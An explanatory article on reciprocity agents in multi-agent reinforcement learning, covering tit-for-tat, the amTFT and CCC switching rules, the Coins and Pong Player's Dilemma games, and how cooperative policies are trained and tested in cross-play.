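# The trained cooperative and punishing policies inside reciprocity agents

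## Reciprocity agents and the two policies inside them

A reciprocity agent is a computer program that plays a game with a partner, cooperating if the partner cooperates and punishing the partner if it does not. Researchers build such agents for social dilemmas, situations in which two parties do best together by cooperating but each could gain by cheating. Most of the agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces two policies, usually neural networks. The agent follows the cooperative policy while it classifies its partner as cooperating, and the punishing policy after a defection. A person writes the rest of the agent, a switching rule that determines which policy acts at each moment.

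The model for this design is tit-for-tat, a strategy for a much smaller game.

### Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these payoffs: mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player's best response is the choice that earns them the most given the other player's choice. Here it is always defection, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 when both could have had 3.

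Repeating the game offers a way out, because a player can now base each choice on what the partner did before. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both, although it was the simplest entry. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) gives four reasons for its lasting appeal: defectors cannot exploit it for long, it earns the full cooperative payoff with other conditional cooperators, it allows cooperation to resume after a defection, and it is easy to explain to a partner, who then has a good reason to cooperate.

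The strength of this reason depends on how much the partner cares about later rounds. The discount factor, γ, measures this. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay, so at γ = 0.6 a payoff of 5 in the next round counts as 3 now. In Garrido-Merchán's worked example, a player with that discount factor faces a tit-for-tat partner. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. Defecting forever brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 6.5, so it is worse than cooperating. But the player can also alternate, defecting for 5 and then cooperating for 0 while the partner retaliates. That is worth 5/(1 − 0.6²), or about 7.81, which is more than cooperating forever.

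Tit-for-tat therefore fails to deter defection at γ = 0.6. It succeeds once γ reaches 2/3, and at γ = 0.8 steady cooperation is worth 15, compared with 13.89 for alternating. Grim trigger, which answers a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, needs only γ = 1/2. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to tit-for-tat punishing for only one round, so that it deters only more patient partners. Even in this small game, a strategy can respond to every defection and still leave defection worthwhile.

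### Games in which cooperation has to be learned

A Prisoner's Dilemma player who wants to punish can pick the move labelled "defect" without having to learn how. Few situations outside a payoff table have such labels. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies, not of single actions. One of its examples is Gathering, a game in which two players move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while, but hits earn no reward.

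Defection in Gathering shows only over a long stretch of play, as a habit of firing the beam at the rival to keep the apples for oneself. Stepping left is neither friendly nor hostile, and a single shot may mean little. Leibo and colleagues therefore counted how often each policy used its beam and set two cut-offs, calling policies below the lower one "cooperative" and those above the upper one "defecting". Some policies can fall in between.

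The formal model for such a game is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward for each player. In Gathering, a state includes the positions of the players and the apples. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state. A policy maps what a player observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. For example, part of a policy could be "if an apple is straight ahead, step forward."

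A value function gives the total discounted reward a player can expect from a given state onwards when both players follow given policies. The 7.5 above is the value for a constant cooperator playing against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.6. The Q function gives the expected return of taking a particular action now and following the given policies afterwards. If the same tit-for-tat partner is about to cooperate and the player will make the best choice in every later round, defecting now is worth 7.8125 and cooperating now is worth 7.6875, so this one defection gains 0.125. Some switching rules use a difference of this kind, calculated from the partner's point of view.

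These calculations were easy because the partner's policy never changed. Garrido-Merchán states the general result that when the other players' policies are fixed, a Markov game becomes an ordinary one-player problem whose solution is a best response. In training, however, the partner is usually learning too. Such a partner commonly comes from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. For example, a program can learn Go by playing against itself. In zero-sum games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play has found strategies beyond human expertise.

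Self-play works less well in social dilemmas. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran it on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each learner a memory of the previous round, so that it could have found tit-for-tat. They also started every game as though both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. They concluded that reciprocity had to be built in. Self-play could still produce the behaviours, but someone had to specify when to use them.

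### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this idea on two games that recur throughout the literature on reciprocity agents. In Coins, two players move on a five-by-five board where coins appear at random places. Each coin is one of two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a partner's coin therefore lowers the joint total by 1, and the players do best together when each collects only coins of their own colour.

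The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong with different scoring, and the players learn it from screen pixels. A player who scores a point earns 1, and the other player loses 2. Each point lowers their combined reward by 1, so the best joint result is a rally in which nobody scores.

In both games, the researchers trained one set of policies to maximise the two players' combined reward, and these learned to leave the partner's coins alone in one game and to hit the ball gently back and forth in the other. They trained another set to maximise each player's own reward, and these learned to grab coins of every colour and to try to win every point. The averages below come from matching the policies against one another, with the Prisoner's Dilemma included for comparison.

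| Player's policy / partner's policy | Prisoner's Dilemma (one round) | Coins (whole game) | Pong Player's Dilemma (whole game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish / cooperative | 5 | 109 | 13 |
| Cooperative / cooperative | 3 | 68 | −1 |
| Selfish / selfish | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| Cooperative / selfish | 0 | −56 | −26 |

In every column, exploiting a cooperator pays best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues also require that mutual cooperation pay more than the average of exploiting and being exploited, which is true in all three games. By their definition, Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma are both sequential social dilemmas, which are Markov games where the payoffs to policies meet the same conditions as the payoffs to moves in a matrix dilemma.

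Whoever sets up a Prisoner's Dilemma chooses its four payoffs, but the 2 and the −7 in the selfish/selfish row depend on which networks the training happened to produce. A selfish policy in Coins that missed half of its partner's coins would have left the partner with more. If an agent punishes by using its selfish policy, the size of the penalty therefore depends on how skilled that policy is.

### What people write and what training supplies

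Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, keeps a running estimate of what its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When this estimate passes a threshold, the agent follows its punishing policy for k turns and then goes back to cooperating. The researchers wrote these rules and chose the rewards for each training run, but they did not write instructions for which coin to take or where to put the paddle in either phase.

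The rule also has to store the agent's memory. A policy whose only input is the current screen has no record of whether the partner stole a coin thirty moves ago, and Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that maintaining cooperation in their two games is impossible without some memory of the past. They chose an explicit tally, which a human can inspect, over a learned memory.

In practice, the switching rule can be separated from the policies it switches between. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a quite different rule from the same two researchers' earlier project. The agent looks only at its own accumulated reward, cooperating while the reward stays above a moving threshold and punishing when it falls below. Instead of training new policies for the Pong Player's Dilemma, Peysakhovich and Lerer applied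 the new rule to the 18 pairs of agents from the earlier project.

A reciprocity agent can also keep the rule and change the punishing policy. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) does this with a streamlined version of the older rule, which has a running tally, a threshold and a fixed number of punishing steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich's punishing policy pursued only its own reward, while the newer one also learns to lower the partner's reward, as the agent estimates it. Described only by their rules, both agents start by cooperating, defect for a while when the partner defects, and then return to cooperating.

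That shared description doesn't specify how the punishing policy behaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who knows the agent will defect for three rounds can expect at most 1 point a round, but in Coins, knowing that the agent will follow its punishing policy for three turns doesn't help a partner predict what will happen until somebody has watched the network play. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner with full knowledge of the game does best by cooperating with an idealised version of their agent. But the proof makes two assumptions about the trained policies: that mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff enough, and that the partner has no better reply to the punishing policy than the one used in the proof.

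These policies can have four faults. A punishing policy is too weak when the partner loses less during the punishment than it gained by defecting, so it still benefits from defecting. It is wasteful when it destroys more of either agent's reward than deterrence requires. It is not credible when the punisher would do better to ignore a defection after it happens, because a partner that knows this has no reason to fear punishment. Either policy is collusive when the agents coordinate in a way that defeats its purpose or harms people outside the game, as two shops' pricing programs would if they cooperated to keep prices high.

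## What the switching rule computes and what it takes from training

The switching rule in approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, depends on four trained policies, although the agent only ever acts with two of them. Training produces a cooperative pair and a punishing pair, each with one policy for the agent and one for its partner. The real partner follows its own policy, which the agent has not encountered before. The two trained partner policies serve as the agent's model of how a partner plays, and the rule uses them to decide whether the partner has defected and how long to punish a defection.

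### The debit

Whenever the partner acts, the agent estimates how much the partner gained by choosing that action over the cooperative one. To do this it runs two batches of simulated games, called rollouts, from the current state of the real game. In one batch, the simulated partner begins with the action that the real partner took. In the other, it begins with the action that the trained cooperative partner policy recommends. From the next turn on, both simulated players follow their cooperative policies in both batches. The agent adds up the partner's discounted rewards in each game, averages them over each batch and subtracts. The result is the debit:

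d = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, c₂)

Here s is the current state, a₂ is the action the partner took, c₂ is the recommended action, and Q₂ is the partner's Q function when both sides cooperate afterwards. A network trained to estimate Q₂ could replace the simulations, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the Q function can be hard to train and that the simulations take a lot of computation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3, and the two batches are identical after that, so the debit is 2. In Coins, a partner that takes a coin of the agent's colour gains 1 immediately. If the detour also makes it late for a coin of its own colour, the later turns of the simulation reduce the debit below 1. The agent loses 2, but the debit doesn't include this loss. A partner that harmed the agent without gaining from it would therefore incur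 no debit, and the agent would keep cooperating.

The rule counts an action as a defection if it earns the partner more than the trained cooperative policy's choice would have, so the standard comes from the trained network rather than from an explicit ban on taking the other player's coins. A partner that took shorter routes to coins of its own colour would therefore earn more than the trained policy does, and the agent would record a series of small debits against it even though its play was harmless.

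The simulated continuation also affects when a debit appears. A step towards the agent's coin gains the partner nothing if the simulated partner then turns back to its own coins, as a cooperative policy should. The debit appears only when the partner takes the coin.

These estimates can be too noisy to use. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, built their own version of amTFT and found that long rollouts made the debit vary so much that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They dropped rollouts for this step and compared only the immediate rewards from the real action and the simulated cooperative one. This removes much of the noise, but it also leaves out any gain that arrives later. In Gathering, for example, this version of the debit would be zero for hitting a rival with the beam.

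Both versions need the partner's rewards. Stastny and colleagues assume that each player fully knows the other's reward function, and amTFT requires this knowledge during both training and play. Morri and colleagues avoid this requirement by measuring the agent's own lost value, using the agent's cooperative policy in place of the partner's.

### The balance and the threshold

An idealised amTFT agent, with exact values and no noise, could punish every positive debit. The practical version adds the debits to a running balance, W, and starts punishing when W exceeds a threshold, T. With T = 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first two defections bring the balance to 4 and the third triggers punishment.

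The agent needs a threshold, T, because even a cooperative partner rarely produces debits of exactly zero. The rollouts are random samples, and a cooperative policy from a different training run will not match the agent's model of it move for move. The agent punishes partners for this mismatch if T is too low, but a higher T lets a partner gain almost that much before the agent responds, and a short game may end before it responds at all. A person sets T, and the right value depends on how noisy the rollouts are and how much separately trained cooperative policies differ, neither of which can be worked out from the rules of the game.

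*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid et al., 2026) treats the same decision as a statistical test. In its repeated games, the players agree in advance on a probability for each action and then watch the actions their partners take. Each player keeps testing whether the partner's record fits the agreed probabilities, and punishes permanently once the evidence against this is strong enough. One form of the test limits the probability of ever punishing a partner that kept the agreement, however long the game lasts, but it covers only partners whose deviation stays the same from round to round. The other form tests one block of rounds at a time and handles any pattern of deviation, but it lacks that limit on false punishment over the whole game.

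A hand-set T has no such limit. Adding one to amTFT would take more than a better formula, because Capitaine and colleagues test against probabilities that the players have agreed on. An amTFT agent's partner has made no such agreement and may never have seen the network that defines how it is expected to act.

### How long to punish

Once W exceeds T, the agent works out how many turns of punishment would cost the partner more than it gained. It looks for a punishment length k that satisfies

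V₂(C, C) − V₂(k) > αW

V₂(C, C) is the partner's value if both players follow their cooperative policies from now on. V₂(k) is the partner's value if both follow their punishing policies for k turns and then their cooperative policies. The left-hand side is therefore the partner's loss from the punishment. The severity factor α, which is greater than 1, makes this loss exceed the gain by a margin. The agent can estimate both values with rollouts, and the calculation uses all four trained policies.

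The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the margin matters. Lerer and Peysakhovich write the discount factor as δ, which is the γ of the earlier examples. Suppose δ = 0.6 and the threshold is low enough for one defection, with its debit of 2, to trigger punishment. In each round of mutual defection, the partner gets 1 instead of 3. Valued at the start of the punishment, the partner loses 3.2 over two rounds and 3.92 over three. But the punishment starts one round after the defection, so at the moment of defecting these losses are worth only 1.92 and 2.35. Two rounds therefore leave the defection slightly profitable, while three deter it. The agent chooses three once α reaches 1.6. At α = 1.5 it would stop at two, and a partner that calculated the payoffs would defect. Setting α to 1/δ, here about 1.67, is safe at any discount factor because it exactly offsets the one-round delay.

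Plain tit-for-tat failed to deter defection at this discount factor because it retaliates for only one round. An amTFT agent can punish for longer, but the length needed depends on the punishing policies. Suppose that mutual defection gave each player a payoff of 2 instead of 1, as it might if both punishing policies were less effective. At δ = 0.8, with α = 1/δ, the shortest sufficient punishment would grow from two rounds to four. At δ = 0.6, no length would be enough, because even endless punishment would reduce the partner's payoff by only 2.5, discounted to the start of the punishment, and deterrence requires a reduction of more than 3.33.

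In Coins, the payoff to mutual defection depends on the skill of the two punishing networks, so the punishment length k does too. The simulations also limit k. Stastny and colleagues computed it with rollouts of 20 steps, which give the same result for a punishment of 20 turns as for one of 50.

After k turns the agent returns to its cooperative policy with the balance back at zero. Nothing the partner does in the meantime can shorten or prolong the punishment, so its best course in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect until the punishment ends. Under tit-for-tat, the partner has to cooperate once and receive 0 before cooperation resumes, whereas against amTFT it receives 1 in each punishing round. With these payoffs, one round of punishment can never deter a defection, because the partner gains 2 now and loses 2 later.

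### What Theorem 1 proves

Lerer and Peysakhovich's Theorem 1 concerns the idealised agent, which knows all the values exactly and punishes any positive debit straight away. Let d* be the largest debit that any single action can produce in any state. The theorem requires that in every state

V₂(C, C) − V₂(D, D) > d*/δ

where V₂(D, D) is the partner's value if both players follow their punishing policies forever. If this is true, and if the partner has no better reply to punishment than the trained one, then the partner maximises its payoff by following its cooperative policy while the agent cooperates and its punishing policy while the agent punishes. A match that starts with cooperation then stays cooperative, and a match that starts in a punishment phase reaches cooperation when the phase ends.

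Because the agent's behaviour is fixed, the partner faces the kind of one-player problem that Garrido-Merchán describes. The problem's state consists of the game's state and the number of punishing turns left. To show that a plan is optimal in such a problem, it is enough to check that the player can't do better by departing from it on any single turn and then returning to it.

While the agent is punishing, the partner cannot gain by departing from its trained reply, because the theorem assumes that this reply is the best one. While the agent is cooperating, an action with positive debit d would bring the partner d more than the cooperative action if cooperation continued, but it triggers k turns of punishment, starting on the next turn. The agent chooses k so that the loss from punishment, discounted by one turn, exceeds d, so the action lowers the partner's total. The agent does not punish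 actions without a positive debit, but these bring the partner no gain.

The inequality in the theorem guarantees that a suitable k exists. As the punishment gets longer, the partner's loss approaches V₂(C, C) − V₂(D, D). If this limit exceeds d*/δ, some finite punishment outweighs even the most profitable defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the condition becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, which holds when δ > 1/2. Grim trigger, which punishes a defection forever, also requires δ > 1/2. So in this game amTFT can deter any partner that grim trigger could, and still return to cooperation after the punishment.

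For a game like Coins, the theorem guarantees its result only if the particular trained networks satisfy its inequality. A designer can estimate V₂(C, C) and V₂(D, D) by playing the trained policies against each other. Finding d* is harder because it is a maximum over every state and action, including states that never came up in training. The designer also has to check the inequality again after every retraining, because new networks change the values on both sides.

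### When the partner has a better reply

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that, for every k and from every state, if the agent is going to punish for k turns and then cooperate, no policy earns the partner more than following its own trained punishing policy for k turns and then cooperating. They call this assumption π^D-dominance, where π^D denotes the punishing policies.

The assumption holds automatically in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply in each punishing round and only the count of rounds left carries over from one round to the next. In Coins it can fail in two ways. First, training may have produced a mediocre partner policy, so that a more skilful player would lose fewer coins during the punishment. Second, a punishment of k turns ends at a known time, so a partner could spend its last few turns moving to a good position for the cooperation that follows.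 This second failure is possible even if the two punishing policies are perfect best responses to each other in a game of endless defection.

In both cases the agent overestimates the partner's loss, because it computes k from V₂(k), the value to its simulated partner, and the real partner gets more. A punishment that is sufficient in the simulation may therefore leave defection profitable for the real partner, and the agent cannot detect this from the numbers it computes.

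The calculation should use a true best response. A designer can set the agent to punish for k turns and then cooperate, train a new partner policy against it, and compute the partner's loss from the value that this policy achieves. If the loss is still large enough for some k, the proof's argument holds. This requires additional training for each punishment length, and the new policy may still fall short of the best possible response because it is also a trained network.

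### Judging by outcomes

Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), the other rule from the same two researchers, does without most of this machinery. The agent does not need to see the partner's actions or know its rewards. It keeps the average of its own rewards so far and compares this with a threshold:

T = (1 − α) ρ(C, C) + α ρ(C, D)

Here ρ(C, C) is the agent's long-run average reward per turn when both players follow their trained cooperative policies, and ρ(C, D) is its average when it cooperates with a partner that follows the trained selfish policy. The slack parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to amTFT's severity factor. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above T and follows its punishing policy otherwise.

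In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two averages are 3 and 0, so a slack of 0.05 puts the threshold at 2.85. Suppose the partner defects in the first ten rounds. The agent receives 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the next nine, so its average is 0.9. If the partner then starts to cooperate, the agent keeps defecting and collects 5 a round until its average exceeds 2.85, which takes ten rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this process "giving flowers to apologize". The punishment ends when the partner has made up for the damage, whereas amTFT's punishment runs for a set number of turns.

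In a game of limited length, chance can push a cooperating agent's reward below its long-run average. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore use simulated games to compute a new threshold for each turn. They replace ρ(C, C) with a low percentile of the agent's total reward up to that turn in games between two cooperators, and ρ(C, D) with its mean total against a defector. In Fishery, their demonstration game, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 and swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. With the tenth percentile and a slack of 0.05, the agent's total stayed above the threshold in most simulated games between cooperators and soon fell below it in most games against a defector.

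Because the slack is so small, the threshold depends almost entirely on the cooperative policies. In the whole-game Coins averages given earlier, mutual cooperation earns 68 and cooperating with a selfish partner earns −56, so the formula gives a threshold of 61.8. If the selfish policy were so poor that a cooperating agent still averaged 0 against it, the threshold would rise only to 64.6. But if training had produced cooperative policies that earned half as much together, the threshold would drop to 29.5, and the agent would accept treatment that it would otherwise have punished.

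### What CCC guarantees

CCC has two long-run guarantees. If the partner always follows its cooperative policy, both players' average rewards converge to those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior leaves the agent's long-run average reward below T, the partner's own long-run average is at most ρ₂(D, D), its reward when both follow the punishing policies. This is less than the partner would get from mutual cooperation.

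The guarantee about defectors doesn't cover cheating that stays within the slack. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects in every 21st round keeps the agent's average at or above 2.857, just over the threshold. The agent never punishes it, and the partner averages about 3.10 instead of 3. Against amTFT, the same partner would add 2 to its balance with each defection and eventually cross any fixed threshold.

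The proof of the first guarantee has to cover the case where bad luck takes the agent's average below T and makes it punish an innocent partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that an agent mixing its punishing and cooperative policies does at least as well against a cooperator as one that always cooperates. The agent's average therefore climbs back above T, and its total reward gets further ahead of what the threshold requires. Once the lead is large enough, the probability of ever losing it is arbitrarily small, and from then on the agent cooperates. For the second guarantee, if the agent's average settles below T, then after some point the agent always punishes. Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume that the two punishing policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner cannot earn more than ρ₂(D, D) against an agent that always punishes.

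The stated limit depends on that equilibrium assumption, just as amTFT's guarantee depends on π^D-dominance, and the two assumptions share a weakness. Self-play training is meant to reach an equilibrium but may not, and a partner that finds a better reply to the trained punishing policy can exceed the limit.

The assumption about mixing policies can fail too. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a room where cooperating means walking to the left side and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps changing its mind stays in the middle and earns nothing. They use two thresholds to prevent this. The agent starts punishing when its average falls below the lower threshold and resumes cooperating only when the average rises above the higher one, so it follows each policy for longer.

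The game itself must also meet two conditions. The long-run average reward must not depend on where play starts, which rules out games where a player can do permanent damage, such as fishing a lake empty for good. And if there are several best ways to cooperate, one player's part in any of them must work with the other player's part in any other. Choosing which side of the road to drive on fails this condition, because either side works if both drivers choose it, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. CCC also offers no general protection against a partner that wants to destroy value and is willing to lose reward itself.

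Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between their two rules with an experiment on human subjects. One person chooses between two dice to decide how to split money with another. One die usually gives an even split and the other an unfair one. A CCC agent would treat the chooser as a defector whenever the split came out unfair, even if the chooser had picked the fair die. An amTFT agent would look at the choice of die, but this requires accurate estimates of what each choice leads to, which it has to get from its trained policies.

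### The learned parts

The table shows where each trained object enters the two rules.

| Trained object | Role in amTFT | Role in CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cooperative policy | Acts during cooperation; continues the simulated games behind the debit and k | Acts while the average is above T; enters both terms of the threshold |
| Partner's cooperative policy | Standard for the debit; continues the simulated games behind the debit and k | Sets ρ(C, C) |
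| Agent's punishing policy | Acts during punishment; helps determine k | Acts while the average is at or below T |
| Partner's punishing policy | Stands in for the real partner's reply when the agent computes k | Sets ρ(C, D) |
| Partner's Q function, if a network replaces the rollouts | Supplies the debit | None |

CCC's threshold does not depend on the agent's own punishing policy. If a designer replaced that policy with one that did the partner no harm, the rule would still start punishing under the same conditions. In amTFT, the same replacement would change the simulated losses, so the agent would punish for longer or no length would be sufficient.

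Stastny and colleagues define a norm as consisting of, for each player, policies that comply with the norm, policies that punish, and a rule that determines from the history of play whether to punish. This definition separates judging from acting, but amTFT separates them only partially, because its rule relies on simulations in which the cooperative policies play both sides. Retraining those policies therefore changes what the agent will punish, even if the rule's code stays the same.

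The code also doesn't show how a person chose the networks. Stastny and colleagues trained cooperative policies for a game in which two players do well only by picking the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives each player 2. The policies were rewarded for the combined total, which is 5 for the first option and 4 for the second. Some training runs still settled on the equal split, and the researchers discarded those policies, though the rule's code would have been the same with them. They also chose their training settings by how well the resulting policies did in self-play, so the partner model inside each agent comes from a run in which the two sides had learned together.

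## How the cooperative policy is trained and what it learns to count as cooperation

An amTFT agent judges its partner against its trained cooperative policies, so it counts whatever those policies do as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as a pair that maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs. They chose this definition for symmetric games like Coins and note that other games may need a different one, because people also care about how payoffs are divided.

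### One reward for two players

In selfish training each player receives its own reward. In cooperative training both players receive the total:

R(s, a₁, a₂) = R₁(s, a₁, a₂) + R₂(s, a₁, a₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the players' own rewards when they take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s. In Coins, both learners therefore receive −1 when either takes a coin of its partner's colour, and 1 when either takes a coin of its own. Stealing no longer benefits the learner that does it during training, so the learners face no dilemma.

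Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training both players on a shared reward is equivalent to training one "super-agent" that controls both and maximises a single number, so the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. Selfish training has no such guarantee, because each learner's best reply depends on the other's policy, which keeps changing. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whenever one learner adjusts, the other has a reason to adjust in turn, and their policies can keep changing without settling. With a shared reward, a change that raises one learner's expected reward raises the other's by the same amount, so neither has a reason to undo it.

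Two learners that are both trained to maximize the players' total reward may still get stuck where neither can raise it by changing only its own actions, even though they could raise it by changing their actions together. A single controller doesn't have this limitation, because it can change both players' actions at once.

A shared reward also gives little information about who earned it, since a player that stood still gets as much credit for a coin as the player that fetched it. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), most research therefore treats a team reward as a weak signal and adds estimates of each agent's contribution. Yet simple learners that received only the team reward have matched those methods on a set of StarCraft tasks. *Avalon-M1* likewise trains language-model agents with only a collective reward, and the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy.

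In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built the single controller as an actual network that gives a probability for every pair of actions, then separated it into two policies. Each player's policy gives an action the total probability of all the pairs in which that player takes it. This can lose information. Suppose the network makes two drivers both keep left half the time and both keep right the other half. After the separation, each driver still keeps left half the time but chooses independently of the other, so they collide in half of their encounters.

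### Do two cooperative policies fit together?

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume cooperative policies are exchangeable. Suppose one training run produces the pair (π₁, π₂), another produces (π₁′, π₂′), and both pairs maximise the total. Exchangeability means that π₁ paired with π₂′ also maximises the total, as CCC requires too, and that each player's share is the same in every such pair. Otherwise, two cooperative players can clash or disagree about how much each should get. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this as a coordination problem on top of the cooperation problem and leave it open.

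Even in Coins, separately trained cooperators don't make the same moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed how much this can matter by adapting grim trigger to the game. Their Grim agent switches permanently to its punishing policy the first time its partner's action differs from the one its own cooperative policy for the partner would have chosen. Two Grim agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish agents, while two amTFT agents averaged 63 and two unconditional cooperators 68. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the averages were −7 for Grim, −2 for amTFT and −1 for the cooperators.

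Grim was no better at recognising an unconditional cooperator. When the two played Coins, Grim earned 109 and the cooperator lost 56, the same result as when a cooperator plays a selfish agent.

The likely reason is that Coins offers many equally good moves. A player can reach a coin two squares up and two squares across by six equally short routes, and when the board is empty the player's moves hardly matter. Grim treats every departure from the route it prefers as a defection. Even if a partner's moves differed on only one turn in a hundred, the chance of 500 turns without a difference would be below 1%. Since the Grim agents scored no more than selfish ones, the first difference must usually have come very early.

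An amTFT agent avoids this problem because its partner earns the same from either of two equally long routes, so the debit averages zero and the agent keeps cooperating. The 5-point gap between amTFT and the unconditional cooperators probably comes from occasional punishments triggered by noise in the simulations.

### Conventions that clash

Comparing payoffs helps only if the differences between two cooperative policies don't affect the outcome. Many differences do affect it, because the players have settled on different conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution.

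In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents in a traffic game where ten agents steer across a grid to their goals. In some training runs the agents learned to keep to one side of the road, and in others they learned to keep to the other. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents that kept to the other side. Adding a few observed actions from an existing group to the training made an agent much more likely to learn that group's convention.

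The amTFT rule would handle such a clash badly. Suppose the agent keeps right and its partner keeps left. In the simulations, the partner's actual move leads to a crash and the recommended move does not, so the partner gains less than it would by complying. The debit is therefore negative, so the agent registers no defection and the two keep crashing. In the published algorithm, a negative debit also lowers the running balance, so the partner could later gain that much more by cheating before the agent punished it.

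Researchers detect a clash using cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which both players receive the same payoff. They get 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third action, they get 1. Self-play can settle on either of the two ways to get 2. In a large population split evenly between them, the average cross-play score is 0, which is lower than the 1 they would get if everyone chose the third action.

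Forkel and colleagues also tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and may give only limited hints. The highest possible score is 25. The researchers kept the shared reward the same and varied the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of a training bonus for keeping several actions probable.

| Entropy coefficient | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
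|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.48 | 24.28 |

A designer who looked only at self-play would pick the lower setting, and the resulting agents would fail with most unfamiliar partners. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough coefficient leads to the same pair of policies from every starting point. But those policies may be poor. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn effectively.

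Another approach, Other-Play, changes the training objective so that agents gain nothing from arbitrary choices between equivalent options. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used the game Yokai to test whether Other-Play still works when different developers write the code. They trained 176 policies from 22 versions of the program and discarded half of the versions because their agents did poorly even in self-play. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. At least in this game, developers who agree on the training method don't also need identical code for their agents to cooperate.

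In some games, separately trained agents work well together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with each other as with their own training partners. Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT agents usually cooperated in cross-play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, which have one obvious form of cooperation. In games with several forms of cooperation, they found a mild loss even between agents trained for the same goal.

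### Who gets the gains

Exchangeability also requires every cooperative pair to divide the total in the same way, which can fail even if the players coordinate perfectly. For example, the total is 10 whether each player gets 5 or one player gets all 10. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) therefore treats fairness separately from the size of the total.

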